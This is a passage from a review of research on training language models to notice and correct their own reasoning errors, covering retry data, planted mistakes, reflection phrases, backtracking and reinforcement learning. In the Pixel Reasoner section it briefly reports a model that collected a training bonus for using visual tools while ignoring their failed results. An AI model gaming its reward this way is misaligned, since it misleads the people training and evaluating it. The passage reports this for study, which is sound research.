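Ye and colleagues also looked for signs that a model trained only on correct solutions can detect a premature step. They used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Just after the model names a quantity, the probe predicts whether that quantity is ready to compute.

Across all possible quantities, the probe was right 99% of the time. But when the model had just made its first mistake in a solution, the probe detected it only about 60% of the time. In these cases the model had chosen a quantity that wasn't ready, so it makes sense that its activations were less informative. A probe can therefore have a high detection rate on arbitrary errors but a much lower one on a model's own errors.

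The next experiment used the probe to guide the model. After each sentence, if the probe detected an error, the program deleted the sentence and had the model write another, up to 10 times per solution. This raised accuracy on 23-operation problems only from about 78% to 80%. Beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and extends the most probable ones, made no noticeable difference even when it kept 32 partial solutions.

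Much of a model's difficulty with self-correction seems to lie in detecting its own errors, although Ye and colleagues conclude that detection is easy and correction is a separate, harder skill. When they replaced the probe with a perfect detector, the same random retries improved accuracy far more. The model could often find a correct step once something reliably rejected the wrong one.

### Adding retry data after pretraining

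Most developers start from a model trained by someone else, so it matters whether retry data helps when added later. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the error-free model on retry data using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small additional matrices. At a planting rate of 0.2, the best LoRA model averaged 92.9%, compared with 91.8% for the error-free model and 96.2% for a model trained on retry data from the start.

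The smallest LoRA model fell to 85.2%, but masking the planted errors raised it to 90.5%. Masking therefore matters much more when only a small part of the model can change. Ye and colleagues suggest that correcting an error requires the model to revise its internal computations, which may take larger changes to the weights than LoRA allows.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than their strong advice against using fine-tuning to teach error correction. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, reached 96.9%, showing that a model can learn from retry data after its original training. It used as many tokens as that training, so it was no more efficient than including retry data from the start. The LoRA runs changed only the embedding matrix and some of the attention weights, so they may have failed because of which weights could change as well as how many. None of these experiments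 used full fine-tuning on a few tens of thousands of traces, which is how ASTRO and many warm-ups work.

### Using a later step as the "error"

Making retry data requires knowing which quantities can't be computed yet, and ordinary solutions don't include that information. Ye and colleagues therefore tried a version that doesn't require understanding the problem. A program takes the opening of a random later step in the same solution, inserts it too early, then backtracks and continues with the correct step.

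This often creates a real mistake, since later steps tend to depend on earlier ones. In the backpack problem, however, the values 17 and 13 are both given, so a solution could state either one first, and a trace that retracts one in favour of the other would retract a valid step. Training on this data can still teach a model not to skip ahead, even without a false statement or a wrong calculation, because the text always returns to the step that comes next in the original solution.

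The simpler version worked nearly as well as the exact one at low error rates. At a rate of 0.1, it raised accuracy on 23-operation problems from 77.7% to 90.1% and the overall average to 95.5%. At 0.5, the average fell to 74.6%, far below that of the model trained on error-free data, and masking did not help. One likely reason is that the data at this rate contains many retractions of valid steps, so the model learns to abandon steps it needs. Another version, which inserted any unused quantity from the problem statement, did less well at low rates, and its best average was 93.5%.

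In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) applied the later-step method to a more practical task, turning questions into database queries. GPT-4o wrote reasoning steps for 9,135 queries, and a program inserted later steps as errors. The researchers then continued pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the result. Accuracy rose from 54.7% with error-free steps to 58.7% at planting rates of 0.2 and 0.3. The method helps outside artificial mathematics, though the gain is smaller and less consistent. On the most difficult questions, three of the five planting rates they tried gave lower accuracy than error-free training.

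They also found that LoRA did badly, reaching at most 50.1%. But they ran LoRA only on retry data and compared it with full training on error-free data, so the gap may reflect a weakness of LoRA on this task in general.

To check that the model had learned to self-correct, Raczkowska and colleagues measured the probability it gave to its own tokens. The probability was lower on average before a backtrack than after it, which they interpret as uncertainty about a mistake followed by confidence in the correction. The training data could produce the same pattern even if the model had not learned to detect errors. The step after a backtrack is always the correct next one, so it is easier to predict than the planted step before it, which is chosen at random from several later steps of the solution.

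### Naming the mistake

A backtrack token marks a step as wrong without identifying the problem. In *Internalized Self-Correction for Large Language Models*, Upadhyaya and Sridharamurthy (2024) replace about 15% of sentences with incorrect ones, then insert a tag that explains the mistake, followed by the corrected sentence. In one example, a list of the first ten positive integers leaves out 7 and 8, and the tag identifies them as missing.

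Predicting a reason is harder than predicting a fixed token, which the model can predict from its usual position. To predict "missing numbers 7, 8", the model has to compare the list with what the list should contain. Whoever builds the trace can easily write the reason because they planted the error.

There is very little evidence for this method, however. Upadhyaya and Sridharamurthy fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with and without planted errors, then gave each model a solution that began by stating that an hour has 50 minutes. The model trained on planted errors corrected the conversion and found that three hours contain 10,800 seconds. The other model continued from the false statement and answered 9,000. The researchers report no benchmark scores, and the only error they tested was also planted.

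### Planting wrong crops and video frames

In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted errors in actions instead of statements. Their 7-billion-parameter model answers questions about images and videos, and it can zoom in on part of an image or select frames from a video. The source datasets, supplemented in part by GPT-4o, identify the region or frames that contain the answer, so a program can easily choose wrong ones. The warm-up data has 5,500 traces that use these operations and 2,000 that use text alone.

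| Material | What happens before the correct operation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Image | No error | 30% |
| Image | One crop that misses the relevant region entirely | 20% |
| Image | Two such crops in a row | 20% |
| Image | One crop that contains the region but is much too large | 30% |
| Video | No error | 90% |
| Video | A selection of irrelevant frames | 10% |

Su and colleagues masked the incorrect operations during training. In their image traces, the model receives the wrong crop and can detect that the object is not in it. The crop gives the model new evidence for changing its approach, whereas a text-only model has to find the problem in text it has already written.

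After reinforcement learning, the full model beat a version trained without the correction traces by 4.0 to 5.8 percentage points on four benchmarks. During RL, the version without the traces used the visual operations more and more often, but the operations increasingly failed. It tended to ignore the failures and answer from text alone, while still collecting a training bonus for using the operations. The correction traces seem to have taught the full model to respond to what an operation returned.

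*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026), which also worked with images, found less benefit from the warm-up itself. Early in RL, accuracy was almost the same before and after the model's correction marker, because the warm-up had mainly taught the format of a correction. The gains in *Pixel Reasoner* also appeared only after RL, since its warm-up model scored below the original model on three of the four benchmarks.

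### Choosing which mistakes to plant

Rules are precise and take little compute, but they need solutions with a regular structure. For ordinary mathematics, a language model can write the errors. In *LEMMA*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) first classified the mistakes that several models made on competition problems. Misread questions, misapplied formulas and calculation errors were among the most common. They then had GPT-4o write solutions containing these types of mistakes, in roughly the proportions they had measured, and mark the first wrong step. They cut each solution at that step and had GPT-4o write a correction. They treated the trained model's own wrong solutions in the same way.

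| Method | Planted error | What follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, exact version | A quantity that is not ready to compute | A backtrack token |
| Ye and colleagues, cheap version | A later step of the same solution | A backtrack token |
| Raczkowska and colleagues | A later reasoning step | A backtrack token |
| Upadhyaya and Sridharamurthy | A false or irrelevant sentence | A tag giving the reason |
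| Su and colleagues | A wrong crop or selection of frames | A written analysis of what it shows |
| Pan and colleagues | A mistake of a common type, written by GPT-4o | An explanation written by GPT-4o |

Pan and colleagues found that training a model on a mix of its own errors and GPT-4o's worked better than training it on its own alone, even though its own are the ones it needs to correct. With about 90,000 traces in each case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 38.3% on MATH after training on the mix and 32.1% after training on only its own errors. They credit the greater variety of mistakes. But the GPT-4o errors also come with correct opening steps written by GPT-4o, so some of the gain may be distillation.

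Planting a greater variety of errors also doesn't guarantee that a model will catch its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues planted arithmetic errors that covered more than 95% of those their models made, yet the models were still much worse at correcting their own errors than the planted ones. Unlike an error planted in an otherwise correct solution, a model's own error may come from a misunderstanding that also affects the steps around it.

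Raising the randomness of a model's output produces more varied real errors, but Pan and colleagues found that many were nonsense that the model would not normally write. The corrections have to suit the model too. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* builds its warm-up from wrong answers by the model it trains. It warns that without this warm-up, the model writes corrections containing tokens so unlike its usual output that the training method has to suppress much of the training signal from them.

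Builders must also decide how much of the solution to discard. An arithmetic slip needs only one corrected line, but a bad plan may require starting over. Pan and colleagues included both kinds of repair. When they removed the fresh starts but kept the number of traces the same, the MATH score fell from 38.3% to 34.1%. The score fell to 22.8% when they let wrong solutions run to the end instead of cutting them off at the first wrong step.

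A bad plan is much harder to plant in a correct solution than a single wrong line. Every line of the failed Countdown attempt that ended at 41 is correct, so there is no error for a program to insert or a judge to mark. Tree search records such failures naturally, because it follows each bad plan far enough to show that it doesn't work.

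## Writing the sentence that announces the mistake

The builder of a spliced trace knows that the attempt failed, but the model trained on it must learn to tell from only the problem and the attempt when to write the reflection phrase. In the Countdown puzzle, these are enough because the text contains both the target, 38, and the attempt's result, 41.

Suppose a problem asks whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, and the attempt is a proof that it is. The proof lists the first few values, 41, 43, 47 and 53, then relies on a theorem that the pattern never breaks. No such theorem exists, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. But no line of the proof contradicts another, and a builder who marks it wrong from the answer key may not know where the flaw is. "Wait, that's not right" would be true after this proof, but a model would have very little in the proof from which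 to predict that sentence.

### What the model learns from the phrase

Suppose the reflection phrase follows every wrong attempt in the training data and no right one. Supervised fine-tuning then pushes the model's probability of writing the phrase towards

$$P(\text{attempt is wrong} \mid \text{problem, attempt})$$

In practice, this is the share of wrong attempts among the attempts that the model can't tell apart from the one it is reading. If it can't tell any attempts apart, it learns the base rate, the share of wrong attempts in the whole training set.

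In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts, 40 are wrong. A model that can't tell right attempts from wrong ones doubts each with a probability of 40%. On average, it doubts 16 wrong attempts and 24 right ones, the same as if it had chosen 40 attempts at random.

Now suppose that 20 of the wrong attempts contain a sign the model can recognize, such as 41 next to a target of 38. The model expresses doubt about all 20. It still can't distinguish between the other 80 attempts, 20 of which are wrong, so it expresses doubt about each with a probability of 25%. That adds 20 doubts, 5 of them about wrong attempts. In total, 25 doubts are now about wrong attempts and 15 about right ones.

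| Wrong attempts the model can recognize | Doubts in total | About wrong attempts | About right attempts | Remaining loss (bits per attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 0.97 |
| 10 of 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 20 of 40 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0.65 |
| 40 of 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The model writes 40 doubts in every row, so the number of doubts doesn't show how well it detects errors. The last column gives the training loss, in bits, that remains after the model has learned all it can. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. This loss falls as detection improves, so training does reward a model for using whatever evidence is available.

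These figures assume the model samples words in proportion to their probabilities. If it always wrote the most probable continuation, it would express no doubts in the first row and 20 in the third, all about wrong attempts.

### Imitating a teacher who has seen the answer

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews self-distillation for mathematical reasoning, where a related problem arises. One copy of a model, the student, attempts a problem. Another copy, the teacher, is also given a reference solution, and it assigns its own probabilities to each next token of the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher is no more capable than the student, but like the builder of a splice, it has information that the student will never have.

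Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the student can at best learn the teacher's average behaviour over all the references that fit what the student sees. The loss that remains is the conditional mutual information

$$I(A; R \mid Z)$$

where $A$ is the next token, $R$ is the hidden reference and $Z$ is the text the student sees. This measures how much the teacher's choice of token depends on the hidden reference. In the illustration, the hidden reference is the mark from the answer key, and the average behaviour is to express doubt 40% of the time.

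They also measured how much the hidden information helps. They cut off a 1.7-billion-parameter model's attempts at different points and had the model continue from there. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the reference solution and 37% without it. Many builders have only the final answer, and with that the model recovered 61% of the time. When the original attempt had succeeded, the model reached the right answer 99% of the time with the reference solution and 95% without it. Hidden information therefore matters most after a failure, which is where a splice places its correction.

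The 37% shows that a model can often recover without help, although some of the cuts must have come before the mistake. A 4-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap after failed attempts, at 67% with the reference and 50% without it.

*PAST* (2026) describes an extreme case. The task is to write a string of identical bits. The student writes random bits, and the teacher has access in advance to the student's last bit. The teacher would succeed every time by always choosing that bit. But the student cannot predict which bit the teacher will choose at each position, so it is still picking bits at random after training. With ten bits, it succeeds once in 512 tries.

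Spliced traces add a further difficulty because the model also trains on words that the better-informed author wrote earlier in the text. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a game in which one of five levers is correct. An expert knows which one, while a learner gets only noisy feedback after each pull. Under some noise settings, a learner that imitates recordings of the expert pulls a random lever and then keeps pulling it, even after 2,000 rounds of feedback. In the recordings, an earlier pull was good evidence of the right lever because the expert had chosen it, and the learner treats its own random pull as the same kind of evidence.

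A reflection phrase could mislead a model in a similar way. In the training data, "I made a mistake" reliably means that the attempt failed, because the builder had checked it. A model that writes this sentence at the base rate may still continue as if the attempt had failed. In the illustration, it would tend to abandon the 24 right answers it had doubted.

A model can also express less doubt when it is shown the answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that it solved at most half the time. When they also supplied a full solution, the model's average use of words such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from 182.5 per response to 8.8. Training the model on 800 correct responses written with solutions in view lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 54.8% to 20.2%,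 while training on 800 correct responses written without solutions lowered it only to 51.0%. The responses written with solutions were also about a sixth as long as those written without, so the missing doubt may not explain the whole drop.

### ASTRO's question and its two verdicts

Every reflection in ASTRO's traces starts with the same question, "But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far?", followed by one of two fixed verdicts. Either the solution "seems to be correct so far", or the writer is not sure and goes back to an earlier step. Kim, Goyal and colleagues chose this order so that the model would learn to judge its work after reflecting on it. Since the question is the same in both cases, only the verdict indicates whether the work is right. The reflection has only "Hmm..." between the question and the verdict, with no calculation that could help the model decide.

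A model could predict most of the verdicts without doing any mathematics. Every backtrack in the data follows a finished answer, so a question in the middle of a solution always gets a favourable verdict. Kim, Goyal and colleagues say the solutions without backtracking contain no reflection. If so, a question after the first finished answer always gets an unfavourable verdict, because every trace with backtracking starts with a wrong answer. By their published counts, about 23,800 traces backtrack at least once and about 3,100 of those twice. A rule that rejects the first finished answer and approves everything else would therefore be wrong only on the second answers in those 3,100 traces.

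This doesn't prove that the model learned such a rule, but two of the published outputs are consistent with it. In the coffee-shop problem, the fine-tuned model wrongly calculates a walking speed of 10.81 kilometres per hour, then writes the question and the favourable verdict. It could have checked the speed by substituting it into its own two equations. One gives a stop of about 190 minutes and the other about 102, so the speed must be wrong.

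The other output comes from the sum-of-squares problem, where the list must not contain its own median. The model generates 5, 9, 9 and 7, calculates the median as 9, and writes that this breaks the rule. It then generates its question and, despite the violation it has already identified, concludes that the solution seems to be correct so far.

The place to go back to is even harder for the model to predict than the verdict. It is the point where the failed path splits from a correct path, and the builder picks that correct path at random from the good solutions in the tree. The model has to name the point before it has seen the correct path.

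### A bare phrase or a named fault

In one of the examples that ASTRO uses to prompt its trace-writing model, a class has 30 students, of whom 6 have both blond hair and blue eyes and 3 have neither. The attempt sets up an equation that leaves out the 3. After the usual question, the example backtrack is "Let's restart our solution from the beginning," which doesn't mention the missing students. The other two example backtracks name a step to return to, but they don't identify the fault either.

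Upadhyaya and Sridharamurthy use tags that name the fault, such as a wrong value substituted for the length of a rectangle. A model can't easily guess such a tag, because a solution has many steps and each can go wrong in several ways. Naming the fault also lets a reader check the step to see whether the tag is correct.

If the sentence announcing the mistake names a flaw that the model has no way of finding, the model learns to produce complaints that sound plausible. It may then claim that a correct step contains a specific error, which could be more misleading than a vague "Wait".

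### The trace as a record of reasoning

A spliced trace reads like one person's account of trying something, noticing a problem and fixing it, but it wasn't produced that way. In ASTRO, a search program collected the attempts, a checker compared their answers with the key, and a template supplied the expression of doubt. When errors are planted, the fix exists before the mistake. This can also happen in ASTRO, because its procedure selects right and wrong endpoints regardless of which the search found first.

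The training text is therefore not a faithful record of any one reasoner's process. The trained model's output may still be faithful, since the model writes the attempt, the doubt and the fix in one run, and the doubt may depend on an error in the attempt. But the training did not require that dependence. A model that expresses doubt at the base rate, whether or not the attempt contains an error, can produce the same words, so a reader can't infer from the wording that the model detected an error.

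### When a model can learn a real check

The hidden-information argument is weaker than it looks, because the answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem itself. Anyone can find the flaw in the prime-number proof by trying n = 40. *ViCuR* (2026), on models that reason about images, includes a proof that a teacher's extra cue creates no information gap if the cue depends only on what the student can also see. By the same reasoning, the mark in the answer key is hidden only from a model that can't work it out in time. Swamy and colleagues similarly conclude that, in their lever game, a learner that trains on its own actions can match the expert whenever the feedback carries some information about the right lever.

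Experiments on Countdown provide evidence that models can learn a useful error signal. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work on search traces as "superficial emulation". They object that a model can't erase its failed steps from the text, and that these can lead it into loops. This objection does not concern hidden information. Their method trains a model to write a backtrack token after a wrong step, and a program then uses the token to discard failed attempts.

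A 1-billion-parameter model solved 27.1% of problems with new targets when it wrote a single answer. Sampling eight continuations, discarding any with a backtrack token and keeping the most probable of the rest raised this to 67.4%. Extra samples alone probably don't explain the gain, since using a separately trained scoring model to pick the best of eight answers solved only 40.7%. The token must have carried information about which attempts were failing.

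On a maze task, half of the training examples contained the token, but the model wrote it in only 6% of its answers on small mazes and 11.5% on larger ones, so it was not simply reproducing the training rate.

Even a short expression of doubt can sometimes start a useful check. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, the researchers cut off failed solutions by two Qwen models, added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the models continue. About 15% of the failed solutions then reached the right answer. When the cut came 90% of the way through, almost none recovered without the added phrase. But the researchers tested only failed solutions, so we don't know how many correct ones the same phrase would spoil.

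They also found that when four reasoning models expressed doubt without any visible error, the solution was wrong only 24.4% of the time on average. Whether this beats guessing depends on what share of all solutions were wrong, because if a model doubted at random, about the same share of the solutions it doubted would be wrong.

A builder can make a real check easier to learn by writing it into the trace before the reflection phrase. In the coffee-shop problem, the builder could substitute the speed into both equations and show that the results disagree. In the prime-number proof, the builder could substitute n = 40 and show that the result is 41 × 41. The trace would then contain a reason for the "Wait", though the model would still have to learn which value to try.

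## Choosing how many corrections to show, and what reinforcement learning adds

A builder also has to decide how many failed attempts to put in each trace. Too few might not teach a model to keep searching, and too many might mainly teach it to fail. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied this number in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, fine-tuning small models on traces with a set number of backtracks and then training the models with RL.

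They used three puzzles. Countdown problems had four to six numbers, and Sudoku used a 9×9 grid with 30 to 60 empty cells. In Arc 1D, the player sees a few rows of coloured cells before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new row.

For Countdown and Sudoku, a program searched for the solution, kept the correct path, and added the chosen number of detours into wrong branches. After each detour, the trace returns to the last point before the wrong turn. For Arc 1D, a detour consists of applying a wrong rule from a hand-written list, noting that the result doesn't match the examples, and trying another rule. One Countdown trace reaches 200 in two steps, then subtracts 47 to get 153. It continues with the word "Wait", a statement that 153 is not the answer, and a return to step 2, where subtracting 76 gives the target, 124.

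In RL, models received 0.9 points for a correct answer, 0.1 for the right format, and none for backtracking itself. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved after RL.

| Puzzle | Backtracks per trace | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 0 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 91.5 |
| Arc 1D | 1 | 86.9 | 92.1 | 85.3 |
| Arc 1D | 2 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| Arc 1D | 3 | 84.8 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
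| Countdown | 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| Countdown | 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| Countdown | 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

All three models did best with one backtrack on Countdown, none on Arc 1D, and five or ten on Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracks. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three puzzles that also differ in many other ways.

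A warm-up can also hurt performance. On Countdown, RL without a warm-up raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0.4% to 47.9%, higher than the model scored with a warm-up on clean solutions or on traces with three backtracks. On Sudoku, RL without a warm-up brought no improvement. The reward stayed at 0.1, which the model earned for its format, so the model had no correct answers to learn from.

On Arc 1D, RL alone reached 23.4%, while RL after a warm-up on clean solutions reached 90.1%. Those solutions use the hand-written rules that solve the puzzle, so much of this gain probably comes from learning the rules rather than how to search.

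### Unstable runs

Qwen2.5-3B solved 14.4% of Sudoku puzzles after a warm-up with no backtracks, 0% with one, 28.9% with five and 0% with ten. The two zeros are more likely due to failed RL runs than to the number of backtracks, because the other two models solved more than 20% with one backtrack and more than 26% with ten. A model that rarely reaches a correct answer early in RL has little to learn from, so a small difference at the start can decide the outcome of the whole run.

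The length limit could contribute. Cai and colleagues capped answers at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens in runs that began from long traces. Qwen2.5-3B's Sudoku answers averaged more than 7,000 tokens after any warm-up with backtracking. An answer cut off before the grid is complete gets no reward, even if the search was good.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that too few or too many backtracks can make training unstable. But they give only one figure for each setting, so readers can't tell the effect of the backtracks from an unlucky run. With one backtrack on Countdown, the larger Qwen2.5-7B scored ten points lower than Qwen2.5-3B, which suggests that differences of this size may not mean much. The researchers describe Llama's Sudoku score with ten backtracks as markedly higher than with five, though the difference is only 1.7 points. The gain from the first backtrack on Countdown is more convincing,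 at 21 to 31 points in all three models.

### Longer answers or better ones

As with ASTRO, longer answers might explain part of the gain. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 109 tokens per answer after the warm-up on clean solutions and 796 after the warm-up with one backtrack. Extra attempts could account for much of the increase from 38.9% to 69.7%. Cai and colleagues also set a lower token cap (1,000 to 2,000) for runs that began from short traces.

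Answer length doesn't explain why the models trained on more backtracks did worse. Answers averaged 883 tokens after the warm-up with two backtracks and 745 after the warm-up with three. The model trained on three backtracks wrote nearly as much as the one trained on a single backtrack, but solved fewer than half as many puzzles.

One possible reason is that every trace in a set has the same number of failures. If each trace has three backtracks, fine-tuning teaches the model to write three wrong attempts first, even on puzzles it could have solved sooner. A fixed number also lets the model predict each "Wait" by counting attempts, without comparing any result with the target.

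RL seems to loosen this pattern. The published Countdown trace with one backtrack is about 60 words long, so a model that averages 796 tokens is probably backtracking many times. If so, the warm-up trained the model to backtrack once, and RL extended this into a longer search.

### A newer model and a mathematics test

Cai and colleagues repeated the Countdown experiment with Qwen3.5-2B, a model from February 2026. It solved 35.2% of puzzles after a warm-up with no backtracks, 47.6% with one, 32.1% with two and 29.3% with three. One backtrack was again best, but the gain over none was 12 points, compared with 31 for Qwen2.5-3B. Two backtracks, which had helped all three older models, did worse than none.

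They also ran a small test on the MATH competition problems, using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The clean warm-up used the solutions that come with the problems. For the other warm-up, a much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rewrote each solution to include an error, a statement recognising it, and a recovery. After RL, the small model solved 20.78% of problems with the clean warm-up and 25.74% with the rewritten one.

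The five-point gain may have little to do with backtracking, because a stronger model wrote only one of the two sets of solutions. The journey-learning texts that GPT-4o polished have the same problem. A fairer control would have the same large model rewrite the clean solutions in its own words without adding an error.

### Warm-ups with wrong answers

Cai and colleagues also tested how much of the warm-up needs to be correct. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with RL alone on eight kinds of puzzle, then collected the trained models' solutions to new problems and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. Finally, they gave the original model a warm-up on either the right or the wrong solutions, followed by RL.

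They could not run the full comparison on Sudoku because RL alone had produced no correct solutions to collect. On all but one of the other puzzles, the two warm-ups either both raised or both lowered the final score relative to RL alone. With Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, the two versions finished at 37.5% and 40.5%.

A solution with a wrong answer can still contain a lot of sound reasoning. In one published output, a model trained with RL alone has to make the target 194 from the numbers 14, 17, 2, 45 and 8. It tries seven combinations, does all the arithmetic correctly and rejects every result, including a near miss of 193. It never finds the answer, and it reaches both 129 and 98 twice. Training on text like this could still teach a model to compare each result with the target.

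This agrees with Gandhi and colleagues' result with Llama on Countdown. Each of their warm-up sets had only 1,000 examples. In the wrong-answer set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still checked its results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target.

The result also holds outside puzzles. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching the web. For the warm-up before RL, they selected attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash that showed four useful habits, including recovering from errors. The average score after RL was 23.5% when all these attempts had ended in wrong answers and 23.6% when all had ended in right ones. It was 20.0% when the warm-up attempts were selected only for their correct answers, and 13.9% with RL alone.

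Before RL, the model scored 9.3% after the wrong-answer warm-up and 11.3% after the right-answer one. RL closed this gap, presumably because it rewards correct answers regardless of what the warm-up contained.

None of these warm-ups used spliced traces, but they suggest that a builder need not discard every trace that ends in failure. *Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly found, without RL, that fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning could beat fine-tuning on human-written solutions, even when the stronger model's final answers were wrong.

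### Traces from the wrong problem

For their other content test, Cai and colleagues shuffled the best backtracking data for each puzzle, so that each problem came with the reasoning and answer from a different problem. The traces still had the right format and the usual number of backtracks. RL then had almost no effect. On Countdown and Arc 1D, the reward rose slightly over the first 60 to 80 updates and then stopped improving.

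One output from the shuffled Countdown model shows what it had learned. The model combines numbers until it reaches 885, making a subtraction error on the way, then writes "Wait", followed by a statement that 885 is not the correct answer. It goes back to step 2, reaches 933, and writes "This matches the problem statement. This is the solution." The expression it submits uses 36 twice and comes to −1,377, so it doesn't match the model's working.

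The model has learned to write one failed attempt, then one expression of doubt, then one success. Its training data did not teach it to compare a result with the target, because the target belonged to another puzzle.

However, besides breaking the link between doubt and error, the shuffle taught the model to use numbers that weren't in the puzzle and to give answers that didn't fit it. Such a model would rarely earn a reward even if it had never learned to write "Wait". A builder could isolate the effect of the reflection phrase by moving only the expressions of doubt and leaving the arithmetic and answers in place.

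Two other experiments suggest that the mismatched answers matter a great deal. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on reasoning swapped between unrelated maths problems never wrote a valid chain of thought, but they still answered 82% of familiar kinds of problem correctly. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) found that models trained from scratch on irrelevant reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. The training data must have kept each answer with its own problem, or the models could not have done this well. Cai and colleagues moved the answers along with the reasoning, so their test can't show whether the mismatched answers or the mismatched reasoning hurt performance.

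A larger set of tests supports the view that the reasoning has to be coherent. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,600 long chains of thought from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They altered the data in several ways and did not use RL. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

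| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled within each solution | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

Removing every sentence that contained a reflection phrase lowered the score by only 3.3 points, so most of the data's benefit did not depend on those phrases. The model could presumably still learn to change its approach from the remaining steps.

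Shuffling the steps within each solution removed the whole benefit. The model trained on shuffled solutions wrote more reflection phrases than the one trained on intact solutions, and more than 92% of its answers began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

### Backtracking against many short attempts

A model that backtracks uses more compute per answer, so a fair comparison should give the same amount to the model it is compared with. *Stream of Search* did not do this. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at equal compute.

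They trained very small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. For each puzzle, they trained a backtracking model on full records of depth-first searches, including the dead ends, and a direct model on only the correct paths from the same records. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model wrote many short answers, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right.

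Equal compute does not mean an equal number of tokens. For $n$ answers of $T$ tokens each, the compute is proportional to

$$n\left[aT + \frac{b\,T(T+1)}{2}\right]$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the model. The second term arises because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. One trace of 4,096 tokens has the same first term as 16 answers of 256 tokens, but its second term is about 16 times as large. For the same compute, the direct model can therefore write more text in total.

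Under these conditions, the direct model did better on Countdown, but the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to depth. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three steps, while their hard Sudoku puzzles have 50 to 60 cells to fill. A direct model has to get every cell right in one attempt, whereas a backtracking model can keep its good early work.

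They tested this explanation by changing the depth. Joining two Countdown puzzles into one reduced the direct model's lead and in some cases reversed it. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells at the start reduced the backtracking model's lead, though results for a smaller Sudoku model were unclear.

On Countdown, the backtracking model had also learned its solver's search patterns, and it tended to reach many dead ends on the same puzzles as the solver. The direct model solved most of the puzzles it could solve within ten attempts. Increasing model size from 3 million to 144 million parameters improved the direct model but not the backtracking one, which was already close to the limits of the search it imitated.

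Less detailed traces worked better. When Qin and colleagues removed the last step of each search from the text, so that the model had to work it out without writing it down, the model solved 124 of 200 puzzles, up from 102. Writing out every failure can therefore hurt a model's performance when it could have seen the problem one step ahead. Loss masking might reduce how much the model learns to copy failures, though it barely changed average scores when Ye and colleagues tried it with retry data.

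After RL, the backtracking model's score on Countdown rose to nearly 70%, although the solver it had learned from found only 57% of solutions. RL used the same puzzles as the earlier training, so the gain did not come from new material. The model also no longer solved the same puzzles as the solver at a given number of mistakes, which suggests it was searching differently.

RL also improved the direct model, which now solved 42.5% of puzzles on its first attempt, but most of these were puzzles it could already solve when given 64 attempts. Its attempts had become so similar that extra ones helped much less. RL improved the backtracking model at every length of search.

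### Why imitation can fail to teach retreat

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, offer a mathematical account of why RL can teach efficient backtracking when imitation does not. They model solving a problem as finding a path through a graph. The path starts at a fork with $W$ branches, each ending at a leaf. One leaf is the target, and the others are dead ends.

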